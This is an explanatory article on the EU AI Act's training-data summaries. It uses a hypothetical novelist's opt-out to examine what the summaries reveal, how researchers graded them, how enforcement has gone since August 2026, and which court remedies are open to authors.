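In a hypothetical case, a novelist's publisher put a machine-readable opt-out in her e-book in 2022, and she wants to know whether a company has since trained a model on the novel. Even if the company has filled in every field of the template correctly, how much she can find out depends on where the company got the book.

### One novel, four sources

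The company may have taken the novel from a free dataset of 200,000 books that somebody else compiled. At 130,000 tokens per book, this dataset makes up 0.26% of the 10 trillion tokens that the company used from public text datasets. The company would not have to name the dataset, and the novelist would find only a general description, such as "fiction in several languages".

A dataset would need about 2.3 million books of this length to cross the 3% threshold. Some pirate collections may be that large. The 7.5 million copyrighted books that the EWC mentions would come to 975 billion tokens, or almost 10% of the total. A company that used them as a single public dataset would have to name it, and the novelist could then search it for her book. But the number of books needed to cross the threshold rises with the total amount of public text. If the company had used 40 trillion tokens of it,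 the same books would make up only 2.4%, and the company could leave the name out.

If a company bought the books from a data broker, it would have to name the collection only if the name was publicly known, regardless of the collection's size. If an author's publisher licensed her novel to the company, the company would only have to tick a box for licensed text, but she could at least ask her publisher about it.

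The novelist would learn the most if the company's own crawler had found her text on a website. If a literary magazine had published the novel in instalments and its site was among the top 10% of domains, the company would have to name the domain, the crawler and the period of collection. The magazine could then check whether its robots.txt file barred that crawler at the time. If the crawler had found a pirated copy on a file-sharing site, the novelist might see the site's name on the list, but she wouldn't know whether the company took her book from it.

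Finally, the company may have bought a paperback and scanned it. The company would then mention digitised books under "other sources", without listing titles. The paperback may not contain the e-book's opt-out.

The novelist could get one more clue from the list of opt-out protocols that the company honours. If the company lists only robots.txt, it would probably have missed an opt-out in her e-book's metadata. That would suggest carelessness, but it wouldn't prove that the company copied her novel.

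Even if companies complied perfectly, an author would therefore still have to guess in most of these cases. For books, the EWC objects to the template itself, so greater diligence by companies would not resolve its complaint.

### How researchers in Dublin graded the summaries

Real summaries contain less than this hypothetical one. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have graded most of the summaries they could find, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Mozilla, where Gahntz works, funded the paper.

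The researchers divided the template into 242 checks. For each check, an evaluator awards a full point, half a point or nothing and weights the score by importance, and a colleague verifies the result. The checks produce a transparency grade, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which measures whether readers can easily access and understand the document. Optional fields count as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more information. Fields that do not apply to a model do not affect its grades.

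In January 2026 the researchers had only five documents to test. Four were public summaries, and the fifth was a file on Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not carry its official title.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
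| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft did not address one question about its data sources, answering instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still trying to understand the requirements.

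In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that companies can produce good summaries, and that if small teams can do it, well-funded labs should manage too. This is a fair point, although the small teams had an easier job. Bria used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 did not run their own crawlers, so they had no domains to list. A large company may have millions of domains to list, but crawlers normally record the address of every page they copy, so software could do most of the ranking.

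A company can get a high grade even if authors can't find their works in its summary. Bria got an A for usefulness, yet a photographer could not tell whose pictures the company had used, even from a correctly completed section on licensed data. Because the checks follow the template, they don't test whether a writer could identify her book. The researchers acknowledge that no rightsholders or other intended readers helped design or validate the method.

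### What the companies left out

By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and assessed 38 of them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It thought another 20 models should have had one. It gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

The most serious omission was the names of the specific websites that providers crawled. The template asks for them, but the lab found that no provider had given them. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no domains in Anthropic's summary. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers either, so website owners could not tell which ones to block.

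The news service MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the scope of the domain list was unclear. That might excuse a list that is too short, but it hardly excuses a company that scraped websites and published no list.

Other answers were too vague to be useful. Anthropic stated that "some data was collected up to" a certain date. Microsoft described measures that it "may use" to filter out illegal content, so an author cannot tell whether it used any of them for the model in question. Google covered whole families of models in a single document, even where the models differed significantly.

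The lab also found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. These omissions may not break the rules. Some of the lawsuits concern older models, whose summaries are not due until August 2027, and companies need not name smaller public datasets or private datasets that are not publicly known.

Some of the missing information is the companies' fault, and some is the Commission's:

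| Information | Does the template require it? | How it could help the novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Main domains scraped | Yes | Could show that a company scraped a site with her text on it |
| Names of crawlers | Yes | She could block them on her own site and look for past visits |
| Release of Common Crawl used | Only the archive's name and a link, if it is above 3% | She could look up whether a page was in that release |
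| Names of small public datasets | No | She could search those still online for her book |
| Titles of books | No | Would answer her question directly |

Providers could easily improve on the third row by stating which version of a dataset they used. Most named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, but the AI Accountability Lab found that they did not specify the version. Common Crawl periodically publishes new releases of its web archive, and anyone can check which pages a release contains. Since the releases are public, giving a release's date seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret, except perhaps how a company had combined several of them.

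Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* also criticises both the Commission, for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures, and the major providers, for not meeting even this lower standard. It was written before the large companies published their summaries.

The ranges have been nearly useless for comparing large models. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the blogger Kieran Maynard compared the summaries of eleven models before enforcement began. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Hugging Face's small SmolLM3 were all in the top range for text, over 10 trillion tokens.

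Maynard found the question about user data more informative. OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on data from users of their services, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not. The answers matter to writers who upload unpublished drafts to such services, but Maynard also pointed out that nobody outside the companies verifies them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

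The start of enforcement probably encouraged companies to publish. The lab found four summaries in January and 39 in early August, and a later count on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider in the August count, but the later list also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The number of models without a summary also rose, from 20 to 46, which may partly reflect a stricter way of counting. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sister model GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, the lab accepted that OpenAI might not need a second summary if it had built Sol from Luna, but said it would treat such models separately in future.

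There are now more summaries, but those from the best-known companies are no more informative. Of the 64 summaries the lab has graded, all 17 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The seven that got an A+ all came from smaller developers, namely Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, described the AI Office's supervision until August as very cooperative. The Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, and they were partly about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered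 informal questions about copyright.

Companies must answer these requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission can also order a company to comply with its obligations and, in the most extreme case, withdraw a model from the market, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Christoph warns that the AI Office has too few staff for its task. He considers the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against the platform X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but imposed no fines in the first year.

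The AI Office also has more urgent matters to deal with than training summaries. Shortly before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that it was likely to deal with priorities such as safety and security first. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new powers. On 4 December, Bloomberg News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to face EU investigations over incidents they had disclosed in the summer, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

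Authors can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report a missing or incomplete summary. A novelist can report that a company has not listed any domains without proving that it used her book. But the most she can get is a correctly completed summary, which for most books would not show whether the company used them. The companies' replies to formal requests go to the Commission, not to her.

### Asking the company or going to court

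An author could also ask the company directly, but the European Commission's recommendation that providers answer such questions covers only web domains that the summary doesn't list. The recommendation could help the literary magazine in the example, but not a novelist whose paperback the company had scanned.

The recommendation is also harder to use when companies publish no list of domains, because website owners cannot tell whether they need to ask. A company can refuse to answer without breaking the Act, and authors cannot easily check a denial. The AI Accountability Lab found that providers rarely describe how they keep up with requests from people exercising their rights.

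Under Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on the enforcement of intellectual property rights, a court can order an infringer, and some others involved, to disclose where infringing goods or services came from and how they were distributed. This can include the names of suppliers. A court might therefore order a company to reveal who sold it a collection of pirated books, although it would first have to decide whether Article 8 covers copies made for AI training. The author's request must be justified and proportionate, and she has to make it in connection with proceedings about an infringement, so she can't use it simply to find out whether she has a case.

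Article 6 of the same directive comes closer to what the novelist needs. It lets a court order the other side to produce evidence under its control, subject to protection for confidential information. But she must first present the reasonably available evidence for her claim and specify what she wants the company to produce. If the company's summary named a dataset known to contain her novel, that might be enough. The summary could then help her enforce her rights even if it listed no titles. If her book was in an unnamed dataset, the summary would give her little to show the court.

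*Like Company v Google* shows how difficult this first step can be even for a business. Advocate General Szpunar saw no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, although he was willing to presume that the Gemini chatbot had used them to answer users' questions. A publisher can ask a chatbot questions to see how it uses the publisher's articles, but can't observe the training. The dispute began before the duty to publish summaries applied, so the publisher had no list of domains to consult.

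Where the training took place may be another obstacle. Szpunar treats whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU as a separate question. If the novelist's book was copied in the United States, she might have to sue there, under different rules on evidence.

A lawsuit over one novel could easily cost more than it brings in. Parliament's proposed presumption of use would lower the risk by making the AI company prove that it had not used the book. The 2004 directive already lets collecting societies and professional bodies apply for court orders on behalf of the rightsholders they represent, where national law allows it. An authors' association that did this could share the costs among many writers, but it would still need some initial evidence that the company had used their books.
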